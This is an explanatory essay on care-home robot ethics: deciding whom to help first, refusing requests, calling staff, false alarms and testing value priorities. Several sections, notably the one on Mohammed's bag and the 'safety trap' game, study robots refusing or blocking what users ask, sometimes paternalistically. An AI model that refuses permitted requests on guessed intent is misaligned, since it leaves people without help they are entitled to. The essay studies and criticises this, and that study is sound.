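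Reichert and colleagues tested the framework in simulation with ten fictional users. Each of the 45 possible pairs negotiated twice, so that each user interrupted the other once. The researchers worked out the expected results by hand, and the robot's decisions matched them in all 90 cases. In separate speed tests, apart from a few outliers, decisions took from about 1 second for the smallest profiles to between 1.4 and 1.6 seconds for the largest. The robot spent about 1 second of this loading the interrupting person's data.

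### What the matching answers leave open

The perfect score is evidence that the software follows its rule. Reichert and colleagues derived the expected answers from the same profiles that the robot used, so any mistake in the rule would appear in both the expected answers and the robot's decisions. To find out whether the decisions are good, they would have to ask people who had not seen the ranks to judge them, preferably including some who had lost their turn. The researchers propose studies with real users.

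The rule treats ranks as if they were quantities. Suppose the robot is guiding someone with Alice's ranks who is elderly, in a hurry and anxious in crowds. Someone with Bob's ranks interrupts with chest pain, which counts as a health condition. Under Alice's ranks, the three needs total 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, against 5 for the health condition. Under Bob's, they total 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, against 3. Because the three milder needs add up to more than the one grave need, the person with chest pain has to wait unless the robot recognises an emergency.

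Alice's rank of 5 for health conditions means they come first for her, but it doesn't show by how much. If her top rank counted as 10 instead of 5, her priorities would stay in the same order, but the person with chest pain would now win by 10 to 8 on her total. The robot's choice therefore depends on the spacing of a scale that Alice may never have thought about. Each condition is also either true or false, so hay fever counts as much as a heart attack.

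Another weakness is that when two users each favour the other, whoever interrupts gets the robot. Suppose Alice's only condition is the small child and Bob's is a health problem. Alice's profile favours Bob by 5 to 4, while Bob's favours Alice by 5 to 3. Each side would accept the other's offer, so the first offer wins, and the person who interrupts always makes it. Swapping who interrupted never changed the result in the test, so presumably no two of the ten users were generous to each other in this way.

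Users can also give false information. If Bob falsely claimed a disability and a health condition, his total by Alice's ranks would rise from 2 to 9, more than her 7. The robot can check a few claims, such as by scanning a boarding pass, and can detect some conditions with its sensors. For the rest, Reichert and colleagues assume that users cooperate.

Insincere ranks are harder to detect than false conditions, because only Bob knows what he really thinks. Suppose the robot is guiding him when Alice interrupts. If he ranks honestly, he gives way. If he had ranked elderly people 5 and everyone else 1, her two conditions would total 2 against his 5. His side would never accept, and he would keep the robot because he came first.

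The corridor case raises problems that the Alice and Bob case does not. The woman at the rail has not made a request through an app, and a resident with dementia may be unable to rank anything, so someone would have to decide whose preferences should stand in for hers. The corridor also involves three people instead of two. Reichert and colleagues suggest negotiating in pairs and then combining the results, but the results may be inconsistent. If the woman would give way only to the caller, the caller only to the man waiting for soup, and he only to her, then whoever the robot helps first will have given way to one of the others in a paired negotiation.

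The framework also assumes that the robot can stop any task at any moment, but a robot holding hot soup cannot. Reichert and colleagues suggest that a later version might put the interrupting person at a slight disadvantage if the current task is nearly done. This would work as a switching margin and delay justified changes in the same way.

### The earlier version with two robots

Self-negotiation developed from a system for settling disputes between robots. *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that each assist one user and need the same thing, such as a lift with room for one wheelchair. The robots take turns making offers over a wireless network, each time disclosing one more of their user's conditions.

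When two robots negotiate, gradual disclosure protects their users' privacy, because each robot keeps its user's profile to itself and shares only as many conditions as it takes to reach agreement. In self-negotiation, one robot already holds both people's data and could simply compare the totals. Making offers in turn leaves a record of how that robot reached its decision, but adds little privacy beyond what the robot could provide anyway.

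Memon and colleagues ran their system on two real wheeled robots, again with ten invented users. Each of the 45 pairs of users was tested four times in an airport scenario and four times in a hospital one. The robots reached agreement in 140 of the 180 airport runs (77.8%) and 132 of the 180 hospital runs (73.3%). In the rest, neither user's profile allowed a concession. All the results matched the answers the researchers had worked out from the profiles, so this test has the same weakness as the later one.

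When there is no agreement, the system falls back on a rule chosen by the operator, such as first come, first served. That rule would have settled roughly a quarter of the disputes. A care home that buys such a system for its sensitivity to residents' values should therefore examine the fallback rule just as carefully.

Users could give different rankings for the airport and the hospital, and 16 of the 45 pairs had different outcomes in the two settings. For example, Alice is a pregnant athlete with an injured leg, and Bob is a 67-year-old retired teacher. Neither gives way at the airport, but at the hospital Bob's profile lets Alice go first because he gives more weight there to people who are injured. Allowing separate rankings seems to be an advantage over using a single list of priorities. But preferences can also change during the day, and *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive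 Systems* (2026) describes negotiation over several uncertain, conflicting values as a problem that research has yet to address.

The negotiations took 0.67 seconds on average and never much more than a second. They took longer when users had many active conditions, because the robots had to exchange more offers. In a stress test with 100 active conditions per user, they averaged 11.5 seconds on the robots' own small computers and 6.25 seconds on a faster external one. Nobody has 100 relevant conditions at once, and the invented users had at most eight.

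Reichert and colleagues' single robot took at most about 1.6 seconds in a test of similar size, presumably in large part because it had no messages to send. The comparison is not quite fair, since their software ran on a powerful laptop.

### How long to deliberate

Memon and colleagues acknowledge that their robots take no account of time while negotiating. They suggest that as a deadline approaches, a robot could disclose all its user's remaining conditions at once, accept a less favourable result, or give up and use the fallback. The deadline itself has to come from the situation:

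Time to decide = time until harm − time needed to act

Suppose the woman can hold on to the rail for six seconds. The robot needs two seconds to put the bowl down and three to travel 2.4 metres, which leaves one second for deciding. Even the quickest self-negotiation would use all of it. Most of that second is spent loading data, so a care home could save time by keeping the profiles of its thirty residents loaded all day. However, this would lose some of the privacy that Reichert and colleagues gain by deleting each person's data after use.

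More thought helps only if the robot still has time to act on the result. A procedure that picks the right person 95% of the time but takes three seconds is useless to the woman, while one that is right 80% of the time and takes a fifth of a second might save her from a fall. Six seconds is also only a guess at how long she can hold on, and she may let go after four. It is therefore safer for the robot to start with a provisional choice and improve it while there is time than to have no answer until it finishes calculating.

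The robot can also begin to act before it has finished deciding. It has to put the soup down whether it goes to the woman or to the caller, so it can do that while it chooses between them. Winfield and colleagues' design allows this because the simulations run alongside the program that moves the robot, without delaying it.

When the robot runs out of time to decide, it needs a fallback action that suits the setting. First come, first served is reasonable for two shoppers who want directions. In the corridor, the robot would follow that rule by continuing to deliver the soup, because the resident waiting for lunch asked first. A better fallback there would be to put the bowl somewhere safe and go to the nearest person in visible danger, which the robot can do without finishing comparing the three residents' claims.

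## Refusing, asking and calling a person

A fallback action helps when the robot has run out of time. Often it has time but still should not decide for itself, because it lacks a fact or the decision belongs to someone else. It can then refuse, ask the person in front of it, or call a member of staff.

The robot should refuse when no explanation from the user would make the request acceptable, as with a demand for another resident's medical records. It should ask when the user has the missing fact and there is time to hear it. It should call a person when someone needs help that it can't give, or when staff should make the decision. The robot still has to do something while it waits for an answer or a nurse, and a refusal leaves the user without what she wanted.

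### Mohammed's bag

In 2023, Paster and colleagues proposed in detail how a robot could refuse a request, for a roboethics challenge at the robotics conference ICRA. Their example is Mohammed, a care home resident with respiratory problems and depression. He misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks a robot to help him relax and to bring his bag from another room, and the bag may contain cigarettes.

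The proposal relies on "intelligent disobedience", a term from guide-dog training. The Israel Guide Dog Center (2025) gives the example of a dog that refuses to step off the kerb, despite its handler's command, because a car is speeding towards them. For a robot, the process has five steps:

1. Global objectives: the robot has standing goals, here the health and safety of people in the home.
2. Local objectives: it works out what Mohammed wants now, which is to relax.
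3. Plan recognition: it infers how he means to do that. It offers him gum that is already in the room, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants to smoke.
4. Consistency check: it compares his plan with its standing goals. Smoking could make his breathing worse, though a refusal could make his depression worse.
5. Mediation: it looks for a way to resolve the conflict, from suggesting another plan to ignoring the instruction.

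Here the robot refuses Mohammed's request and suggests that he meditate, chew gum or talk to a nurse. A visitor who made the same request would hear only that smoking is not allowed. Paster and colleagues want the robot to explain its refusals. But the gentler reply they wrote for Mohammed leaves out the reason, so he has no chance to say that he only wants his phone.

Plan recognition is the weakest step. The robot's model contains three ways to relax (gum, meditation and smoking), so when Mohammed turns down the gum and insists on the bag, the obvious conclusion is that he wants to smoke. Paster and colleagues admit that the bag might hold a phone. Asking him what he wanted from it would have taken a few seconds. Even if he did want cigarettes, the home bans smoking but not bags, and a human carer might well bring it and remind him of the rule. If the robot refuses, he may get up and fetch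 it himself.

The proposal also assumes that Mohammed shares the robot's goals for his health. He may prefer to smoke, in which case the refusal is paternalistic in the same way as C-bot's drinking limit. Paster and colleagues concede this, and they acknowledge that they offer no guidance for several users with conflicting aims. They proposed a design and suggested tests for it, but reported no results.

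Later work has developed the idea mostly through argument, mathematics and simulation. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, restates the five steps and applies them to problems further ahead. A guide robot might be able to take the next turn safely but predict that the route leads to a crossing its user cannot manage. It should suggest another route while she can still take one.

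*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the same relationship as a game in which the user proposes actions and the robot obeys or blocks them. The robot gains a point for blocking a harmful action, loses one for blocking a harmless one, and gets nothing when the user reaches her goal. Hornig and Mirsky show that if the goal can be reached safely and both sides play optimally, the user will reach it. Otherwise they are in a "safety trap", where the robot can keep gaining points for blocking harmful actions while the user never reaches her goal.

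Mohammed could be in much the same position if he spent the afternoon asking for his bag while the robot kept offering him gum. The mathematical result also assumes that the surroundings never change and that the robot always recognises harm. A care robot needs a way to end such a loop, and the simplest is probably to call a person after the second refusal.

### Which condition fails

Robots should also decline some requests that raise no moral question. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions for accepting an order. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now. Its role must oblige it to obey the person giving the order, and the task must not violate a moral or other norm.

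The requests below each fail on a different condition. The glass of water comes from *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) and the medical report from Paster and colleagues, while the others are invented:

| Request | Condition that fails | A useful response |
|---|---|---|
| A haircut, from a robot with no program for it | Knowledge | Say so and offer to book the hairdresser |
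| Help out of a chair, from a robot whose arm cannot bear the resident's weight | Ability | Call a carer |
| A glass of water, while another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest | Timing | Call for help, go to the other patient, and say the water will come later |
| A visitor's order to serve his mother first every day | Role | Refer him to the nurse in charge |
| Another resident's medical report | Permissibility | Refuse and explain that it is private |

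The table leaves out Mohammed's bag because the robot can't tell whether any condition fails until it asks him. Which failure the robot mentions also matters. If somebody asks a busy robot for a neighbour's medical report and it answers "not now", the person may reasonably come back in an hour.

Briggs and Scheutz built these checks into Nao, the small humanoid that the Andersons also used. When a person told it to walk off the edge of a surface, it refused because there was no support ahead. It obeyed after the person promised to catch it. The promise counted as an exception to the safety rule, but the published rules include no check on whether the person could catch the robot. That may be good enough when only the robot can fall, but not when one frail resident promises to catch another.

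The safety rule is also too broad for a care home. It makes the robot decline any action that could possibly harm someone, unless the robot has been given an exception. Carrying soup, opening a door and taking someone's arm could all harm someone. A care robot has to consider how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that users should be able to overrule a refusal when the danger is only to themselves, but not when it is to other people. Mohammed could therefore overrule a refusal meant to protect his lungs, but not one meant to protect his neighbours from fire. This division seems sensible, and it gives him more say than the original proposal does.

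The scheme is less convincing when the robot objects on ethical or legal grounds. The user may still overrule it after a dialogue about the reasons, if she accepts liability. In one of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails, but the people who would receive them have not agreed to anything. Accepting liability also means little if the user has dementia.

### How people react to a refusal

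People seem to trust a robot more when it refuses an order for a good reason. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, asked volunteers from two US Navy research centres to read about two warehouse robots. A worker told each robot to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One obeyed, and the other refused, citing safety regulations. The 55 participants included in the analysis rated the refusing robot 3.75 for trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 5, and the obedient one 2.84. They found the refusing robot somewhat less predictable, and wanted a way to monitor decisions about equally for both robots.

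The refusal in this story was correct, and the worker had presumably not noticed the exit. Briggs and Wasylyshyn did not test mistaken refusals, but they suspect that people could trust a robot that refuses by mistake less than one that always obeys. Mohammed's robot might well be making such a mistake.

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, compared styles of refusal. They showed 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, ten written scenarios in which someone gave a robot a clearly risky order, such as lifting a crate above its rated capacity. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative. The two refusals scored almost the same, so the study offers good evidence for refusing dangerous orders but hardly any for choosing one style over the other.

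Kuzmenko and Shvai then used the ratings to build a simulated human partner and trained software to respond to its orders. When they removed the options of asking for clarification and proposing an alternative, the rate at which risky orders led to harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. The software also became much worse at identifying which orders to refuse. But no one in the human study had rated a robot that asked a question. The researchers built the benefit into the simulation by having each question halve the random error in the robot's estimate of risk, so the software unsurprisingly did worse without questions.

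Neither study included people who depend on a robot for care, and wording may matter more to them. *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* (Respess, Blalock and Lobaton) describes a pilot in which 11 older adults and 9 family carers met a talking humanoid. Many of them worried about patronising or infantilising language. A robot could easily come across that way if it suggested chewing gum when an adult asked for his own bag.

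### When to call the nurse

A simple rule for calling compares the harm the robot expects with the cost of the call:

Call if probability of harm × severity > cost of the call

All three quantities need a common unit, and minutes of a nurse's time will do. Suppose a call takes a nurse away from other work for 6 minutes. The home also judges that leaving a fallen resident on the floor until the next round would be as bad as losing 300 minutes of nursing. The robot should then call whenever the chance of a fall is above 6 ÷ 300, or 2%. With invented figures for some other cases:

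| What the robot notices | Probability of harm | Severity | Expected harm | Call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thump from a side room | 5% | 300 | 15 | Yes |
| A resident who is bored with her television channel | 90% | 2 | 1.8 | No |
| A skipped dose of a mild painkiller | 30% | 15 | 4.5 | No |
| A skipped dose of insulin | 30% | 600 | 180 | Yes |

Severity should include only the harm that a call can prevent. A nurse can't undo a fall, but she can shorten the time the person spends on the floor. *Robots in Nursing Homes* (Malinsky, McNicoll and Gravenstein, 2025) reports that 78% of people over 65 who fall need help getting up, and that a long wait can lead to dehydration, infection and muscle breakdown.

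The loss from calling the nurse depends on what she is doing. If she is behind a closed door with someone who is having a seizure, the loss might be 100 minutes instead of 6, and the thump would no longer justify the call. The robot usually can't tell what she is doing, so staff need a quick way to mark themselves as busy and a colleague who receives the calls instead. The rule is also risk-neutral in Thoma's sense, and a more cautious home would set the robot to call sooner.

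### What false alarms cost

With a threshold of 2%, most borderline calls will be false alarms. Of every 20 thumps with a 5% chance of being a fall, 19 are something else. Each wasted trip costs 6 minutes, which the rule already counts, but it also makes staff a little less likely to hurry next time. The rule therefore needs another term:

Call if probability × severity > cost of the call + (1 − probability) × damage done by a false alarm

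Malinsky and colleagues give an average of 1.7 falls per nursing home resident per year. In a home with thirty residents, that is 51 a year, or about one a week. If each false alarm lowers the chance that staff respond promptly to that week's fall by 1 percentage point, the damage is 0.01 × 300 = 3 minutes, and the threshold rises from 2% to about 3%. With a 5-point drop, the damage is 15 minutes and the threshold is nearly 7%. The robot would then ignore the thump, even though the resident in the side room is in as much danger as before.

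Something similar happened in a South Australian trial that used fixed cameras and microphones instead of robots. SA Health's *Evaluation of the CCTV Pilot Project* reports that the trial ran at two sites for a year from March 2021. The system monitored for falls, screams and calls for help, and an off-site monitoring centre then telephoned the staff (Crikey, 2022). According to a ministerial answer in the Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2022), about 12,000 alerts did not correspond to real events, staff were unable to respond to the alerts in the final months, and at least one unanswered alert was for a real fall.

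That is about 33 false alerts a day across the two sites. At 6 minutes each, checking them all would have taken more than three hours of staff time a day. Hospitals have the same trouble with their monitors. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

Unlike a fixed camera, a robot can go and look before it calls a person. Suppose it hears 400 thumps, of which 20 are falls. At 6 minutes per call, calling every time takes 2,400 minutes. If the robot looks first, recognises 95% of the falls and mistakes 10% of the other thumps for falls, it makes 19 + 38 = 57 calls, which take 342 minutes. The one fall it misses leaves someone on the floor and adds another 300 minutes, but the total of 642 is still much less than 2,400.

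A better handover could avoid that. Malinsky and colleagues planned a patrolling robot whose alerts ring on a tablet at the nurses' station, where a map shows its location. Whoever answers can see the room through the robot's camera and talk to the resident. If each check takes 1 minute instead of 6, the nurse could check all 400 thumps in 400 minutes and, if the picture is clear, miss nobody. For this task, making it easier to involve a person may do more good than improving the robot's judgment.

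The planners aimed to keep false alarms to at most 10% of alerts, which is very demanding. A robot that checks thirty rooms once an hour for twelve hours a day makes 2,520 checks a week. If it wrongly reports a fall in 1% of them, it will raise about 25 false alarms for every real fall. A strict cap could also make the robot too reluctant to call. If it waited until it was 90% sure, it would not call when there was an even chance that somebody was on the floor. The plan was to cover 110 residents for three months. A registry entry for the company's study, *Autonomous Navigating Robot for Detecting Falls and Risk of Falls*, lists it as terminated with 40 participants.

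### Too little time, too many questions

Asking helps only if the answer comes in time. The woman at the rail may have six seconds, and a question and answer could take three of them. Calling need not delay the robot, which can page the nurse while it puts down the soup. In an emergency, it should call and act at the same time. It also needs instructions in case nobody answers, such as staying with the resident and trying a second member of staff.

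When nothing is urgent, the robot may ask too much. A resident who has to approve every step might as well do the job herself, if she can. Mirsky notes that people may find a robot's questions intrusive, especially frequent or badly timed ones. Many of these questions will have nothing to do with ethics. According to *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026), robots in field deployments answered many of their users' remarks with a stock reply meant for remarks they could not interpret with confidence.

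The rule for calling a person also works for questions, with a lower threshold. Suppose a question takes half a minute of the user's attention. If the robot has a 20% chance of fetching the wrong cardigan and a mistake wastes 2 minutes, the expected loss is 0.4 minutes, so it should bring one without asking. If it has a 2% chance of bringing the wrong pills and that mistake is as bad as losing 300 minutes, the expected loss is 6 minutes, so it should ask. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest that the robot examine a command only when something triggers a check, such as an interrupted task, a low battery or a possible breach of a norm.

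The wording of a question can also mislead. If someone orders a robot to destroy a notebook and the robot asks "the red one or the green one?", it implies that it would destroy either. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) presents a system that can instead reply that it is not allowed to destroy either.

Users may not want the same division of control all day. *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that blind visitors exploring a museum with a robot guide kept switching between following it and deciding for themselves. A setting that users choose only once would not allow this.

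### A robot that reports on its user

When a robot calls a nurse, it also tells the nurse something about a resident. Staff in the Swiss nursing home wanted to hear about refusals, but Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents may feel staff are watching them through the robot if it passes on information about their physical or mental condition without their consent. ElliQ's code of ethics, which Berlinger and colleagues reproduce, allows the robot to share data only with the user's explicit and specific permission. Under that rule, the robot could still alert a caregiver if the user had agreed beforehand which events to report and to whom.

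A robot deciding whether to call a person should also count the trust it may lose by calling. Suppose it tells a nurse that a resident skipped her walk, and the resident becomes 10 percentage points less likely to mention her next dizzy spell. If hearing about the dizziness would be worth 300 minutes, the expected loss is 30 minutes, five times as long as the nurse's trip.

This is a good reason to keep minor matters private, but not to stay silent when somebody is on the floor. Malinsky and colleagues' robot would tell a fallen resident that it was getting help, so at least it would not report on her in secret. The robot can also limit what it passes on. If Mohammed is miserable, it can ask whether he would like company and, if he says yes, tell the nurse only that. If he has lit a cigarette in bed, his neighbours' safety matters more than his privacy, and the robot should call for help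 at once and tell him it is doing so.

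## Testing whether the robot's priorities are acceptable

The home should test the robot's decisions about whom to help and when to call a nurse before they affect residents. The tests should show whether the robot follows the priorities people gave it, whether those affected accept the priorities, and whether the robot behaves acceptably in situations nobody planned for.

A robot can do well on one of three tests and badly on the others: whether it follows its rules, whether those rules are acceptable, and whether it notices when someone needs help. Suppose a care home has decided that a person in visible danger comes before a delivery. An engineer can check that the robot follows this rule by stumbling in front of it fifty times. Finding out whether the rule is acceptable requires asking the residents, including someone whose meal was delayed because of it. Neither check covers a woman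 who has broken her hip and is sitting quietly on the floor because it hurts less to keep still. She may not appear to be in danger, so the robot could pass her and continue its delivery without breaking a rule that all the residents accept.

Most earlier tests dealt with only part of this. Reichert and colleagues showed in 90 simulated cases that their robot followed its users' rankings. The Andersons asked whether ethicists agreed with GenEth's principles, but not whether residents did. The ASIMOV benchmark compares models' answers with people's, mostly on whether an instruction is bad. Three studies from 2026 use harder choices, in which each option has some merit.

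### Household conflicts in RobotValues

A robot finds water on the hallway floor and a woman crouching against the wall, crying. It could mop up before anyone slips or try to comfort her. In *ROBOT VALUES*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) present 8,707 household scenes of this kind, with 59,612 possible actions in total, to find out which values the AI models that plan robots' actions tend to favour.

They made the scenes almost entirely with AI. To vary the households, they took respondents from the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries. For each scene, they gave a language model one respondent's details, such as age, health and job, along with a room and a time of day. The model wrote a scene in which a robot has to make a choice that reasonable people could disagree about. A model then proposed 17 actions, each based on a different value, such as privacy, honesty or efficiency.

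For every action, a model also invented a first-person reaction for each person affected, including whether they would support the action. A model then used these reactions to work out which value the action prioritized. Finally, an image generator drew the scene from the robot's viewpoint, without showing any part of the robot, so that the test would not depend on a particular body.

After each stage, another model, GPT-5.4-mini, answered yes-or-no questions about the samples, such as whether a robot could feasibly carry out the action, and the researchers dropped any sample that got a "no". They had first tried a five-point scale, but the model gave a 4 or a 5 more than 85% of the time. One researcher then checked the remaining 10,073 images by hand, spending about 30 hours, or roughly 11 seconds per image, and removed 1,366 with faults such as malformed bodies. This left 54% of the original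 16,000 scenes.

Han and colleagues tested ten fairly small models that roboticists use, including Qwen3-VL-2B, RoboBrain2.0-7B and two versions of Cosmos-Reason2. They left out Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 because of its cost and limits on how fast they could query it. Each model was given the picture, a description of the robot's task and the list of actions, and had to choose the most appropriate action. It did this five times per scene, with the actions in a different order each time.

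The researchers turned the choices into a ranking of values with the Bradley-Terry model, a method that can also rank chess players from their results. Each value gets a strength, w:

Chance of preferring value A to value B = w(A) ÷ (w(A) + w(B))

If safety had a strength of 3 and privacy a strength of 1, a model would choose the safety action over the privacy action three times out of four. Appearing more often among the options does not increase a value's strength. This matters because 27% of the actions are based on safety and only 8% on privacy.

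The models tended to favour safety and accommodation, which means fitting in with what people are doing. They gave low priority to privacy and to protecting sensitive information. This isn't necessarily a fault, since many homes would also put safety first. But every group in the Swiss nursing home that Zhong and Schmiedel studied was worried about privacy, so a home like that would probably want to change the robot's default.

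### Whether instructions change the robot's choices

Han and colleagues therefore told the models which value to put first. They separated the cases in which this value matched the model's usual choice from those in which it did not. These are some of the results, including the best and worst models in the conflicting cases:

| Model | Correct when the instruction matches its usual choice | Correct when the instruction conflicts with it |
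|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 79.7% | 24.6% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 69.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.8% | 18.5% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 71.8% | 13.4% |
| Choosing at random | about 35% | about 20% |

The instructions had some effect, since a model that ignored them and repeated its usual choice would score zero in the last column. But the models still chose wrongly about four times out of five, and six of the ten scored below chance. Misunderstanding explains only part of this, because even when a model could correctly name the value behind an action, it followed the conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time.

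If a care home set such a robot to "put privacy first", the robot would mostly follow that instruction only where it would have protected privacy anyway. This problem can be missed when results are reduced to a single overall score. Qwen3-VL-2B would get a respectable-looking score of about 72% if nine out of ten test cases matched its usual choice.

Training worked much better than instructions. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-2B on 70% of the scenes and tested it on scenes they had kept back, where its score in conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. Those scenes came from the same process as the training scenes, so the high score is weak evidence of how the model would perform in an unfamiliar care home. On an earlier set of written questions and replies, the model's accuracy at choosing the reply that fitted a requested value rose only from 48% to 53.5%, though a smaller gain was to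 be expected because that set had nothing to do with robots.

RobotValues tests fairly well whether a model follows a stated priority, but it offers almost no evidence on whether people would accept the resulting behavior, because a language model generated the reactions of everyone in the scenes.

### Whom to help first, in four countries

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) used an existing survey of people as the standard for judging a robot's priorities. The study cast four language models as robots that had to choose which side to help first. In a dementia therapy session, the choice was between three distressed residents and one. Other scenarios involved a child and a grandparent who both faced a night of distress, and a chief executive and a homeless patient who both risked a setback in their rehabilitation.

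There were nine scenarios, covering care, education and public services. The researchers put each one to the models in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. They also worded the request in four ways and asked for 100 answers each time:

4 models × 9 scenarios × 4 countries × 4 wordings × 100 answers = 57,600 decisions

The yardstick was the Moral Machine experiment, in which about 2.3 million people chose online whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The experiment's website scores how strongly each of 117 countries prefers, for example, to spare the larger group:

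Score = (country's preference − weakest preference) ÷ (strongest preference − weakest preference)

The United States scores 0.68 on the preference for the larger group and Japan scores 0. People in Japan still favoured the larger group overall, but less strongly than people in any of the other 116 countries.

Ng and Kasneci checked whether the models' answers put the four countries in the same order as the survey. Four countries make six pairs, and a measure called Kendall's τ (tau) counts how many pairs match:

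τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

If four pairs match, one is reversed and one is tied, τ is (4 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.5. A perfect match gives 1, and a model that treats every country identically gets 0. The results were mostly close to zero:

| Model | τ | Sets of 100 answers that were all the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.315 | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.069 | 52.8% |
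| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.051 | 60.4% |

The models departed from the survey in different ways. GPT-4o, for example, usually helped the larger group at the same rate in all four countries. Across the models, about 31% of the answer sets for the United States and Mexico matched the survey in both the order of the countries and the direction of the preference, compared with 19% for China and 17% for Japan. The American and Mexican figures are partly luck, since many of the matching sets came from a model that nearly always gave the same answer.

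The choices between people of different status are the most worrying for a care home. In the American scenarios, DeepSeek R1 helped the higher-status person first about 3% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite about 90% of the time. GPT-4o mostly favoured the homeless patient over the chief executive in rehabilitation, but favoured a celebrity over an ordinary traveller when both needed to rebook a ticket. Who gets help first could therefore depend on which model the manufacturer bought. All four models are now old, so these figures don't describe the latest robots, but a tester could put the same questions to a new one.

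Telling a model which country it was in did not improve the match. Asking it to reason step by step made the match slightly worse, with a τ of −0.079. Adding examples of what people in that country tend to prefer raised τ to 0.319. But the researchers wrote these examples to fit the survey, so the improvement partly measures whether a model can use a hint. Even with the hint, the models got worse at choices between larger and smaller groups.

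### Matching a country is not the same as being acceptable

Ng and Kasneci present the survey as a description of what people prefer, not as a standard that robots ought to meet. This distinction matters most for social status. A robot that tossed a fair coin between the executive and the homeless patient in every country would get a τ of about zero, the same as a robot with no sensitivity to culture. But tossing a coin is fairer than copying a national preference for high-status people, and copying that preference might be illegal in some places.

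The comparison also assumes that a country's preferences about who should survive a car crash carry over to who should get help first, which nobody has checked. The survey dates from 2016 and 2017, and each combination of setting and choice had only one scenario.

The models also always saw the larger, younger or higher-status side as option A. To check whether they favoured the first option, the researchers subtracted the same small amount from every result and found that little changed. This check could not have shown much, because subtracting the same amount from every country's result can hardly alter the countries' order. Swapping the options would have been a better test.

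Even if the robot's priorities perfectly matched Japanese preferences, that would not show what the thirty residents of a particular home in Osaka want. The residents are older than most people who play moral games online, and they have to live with the robot's choices between them.

### What people expect of a robot

Another way to choose priorities would be to have the robot copy what people do, or say they would do, but people may judge a robot differently from a person who makes the same choice. In 2015, the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues reported two online experiments in which a total of 316 participants read about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners. A repairman or a robot could switch it to a side track, where it would kill one. Participants expected the robot, more than the repairman, to sacrifice one miner for four, and they blamed it more than him if it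 did nothing.

Later studies have supported the finding about blame better than the finding about expectations. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, report that Malle's team has since run thirteen studies and found that people hold robots and humans to similar norms in such dilemmas. The difference that has persisted is that people blame a human less than a robot for doing nothing. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found similar patterns of blame in Japan and the United States.

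People treat a robot that only gives advice similarly. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021), the repairman asks a robot or human assistant what to do. When the assistant advised leaving the train alone, the average blame rating was 5.3 out of 10 for the robot and 3.4 for the human. When it advised switching tracks, the ratings were closer, at 4.2 and 3.3. These averages exclude 39% of the people who read about a robot, because they said that blaming a robot made no sense. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of blame, but a care home also has to consider residents who hold this view.

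Chen and Xie repeated the mine scenario with 1,002 American adults in August 2025 and added the people behind the robot. Each participant judged one of four cases:

| Who is making the choice | It is permissible to switch tracks | They should switch tracks |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, when they program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

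The small difference between the repairman and the robot could easily be chance. Mentioning the engineers made a clearer difference, reducing support for the robot switching tracks by about 10 points, even though every robot has programmers. Participants may have disliked turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or they may have objected to letting a machine decide at all. Chen and Xie's figures cannot separate these explanations.

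### Why a proxy should not simply copy people's answers

Given these results, a designer could copy at least three sets of answers: what people think a human should do, what they think a robot should do, and what they think engineers should make a robot do. The majority view was the same in all of Chen and Xie's cases, but it may change when opinion is more evenly split. If 55% of people thought a robot should leave the soup and go to the caller, and mentioning the manufacturer lowered that share by 10 points, the majority would reverse.

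People in the mine study became less willing to sacrifice one person to save four when they thought about the manufacturer's engineers. This drop also fits poorly with Thoma's argument that a manufacturer has more reason than an individual to aim for the best total result. The cases differ, since Thoma's rescue centre takes a risk and does not kill anyone. Still, a company that follows her reasoning should expect some of the public to object once they learn it chose the policy deliberately.

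The wording of the question matters too. About 13% of Chen and Xie's participants gave answers that seem inconsistent, mostly by saying that the train should go to the side track but that sending it there was impermissible. They may have meant that every option was wrong and this one was the least bad. A designer who asked only what should happen, or only what was permissible, would miss this, and a robot trained on the answers might never apologise for choosing the least bad option.

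Designers also can't learn much from mine-train dilemmas about how to divide a nurse's or a robot's time. Chen and Xie cite a 2025 study by Kneer and Viehoff on allocating scarce resources, in which people were more likely to want fairness put ahead of the greatest total benefit when an AI system was choosing than when a human was. If residents feel the same way, a robot that copied an experienced nurse's choices could seem unfair to them, even though they would accept the same choices from the nurse.

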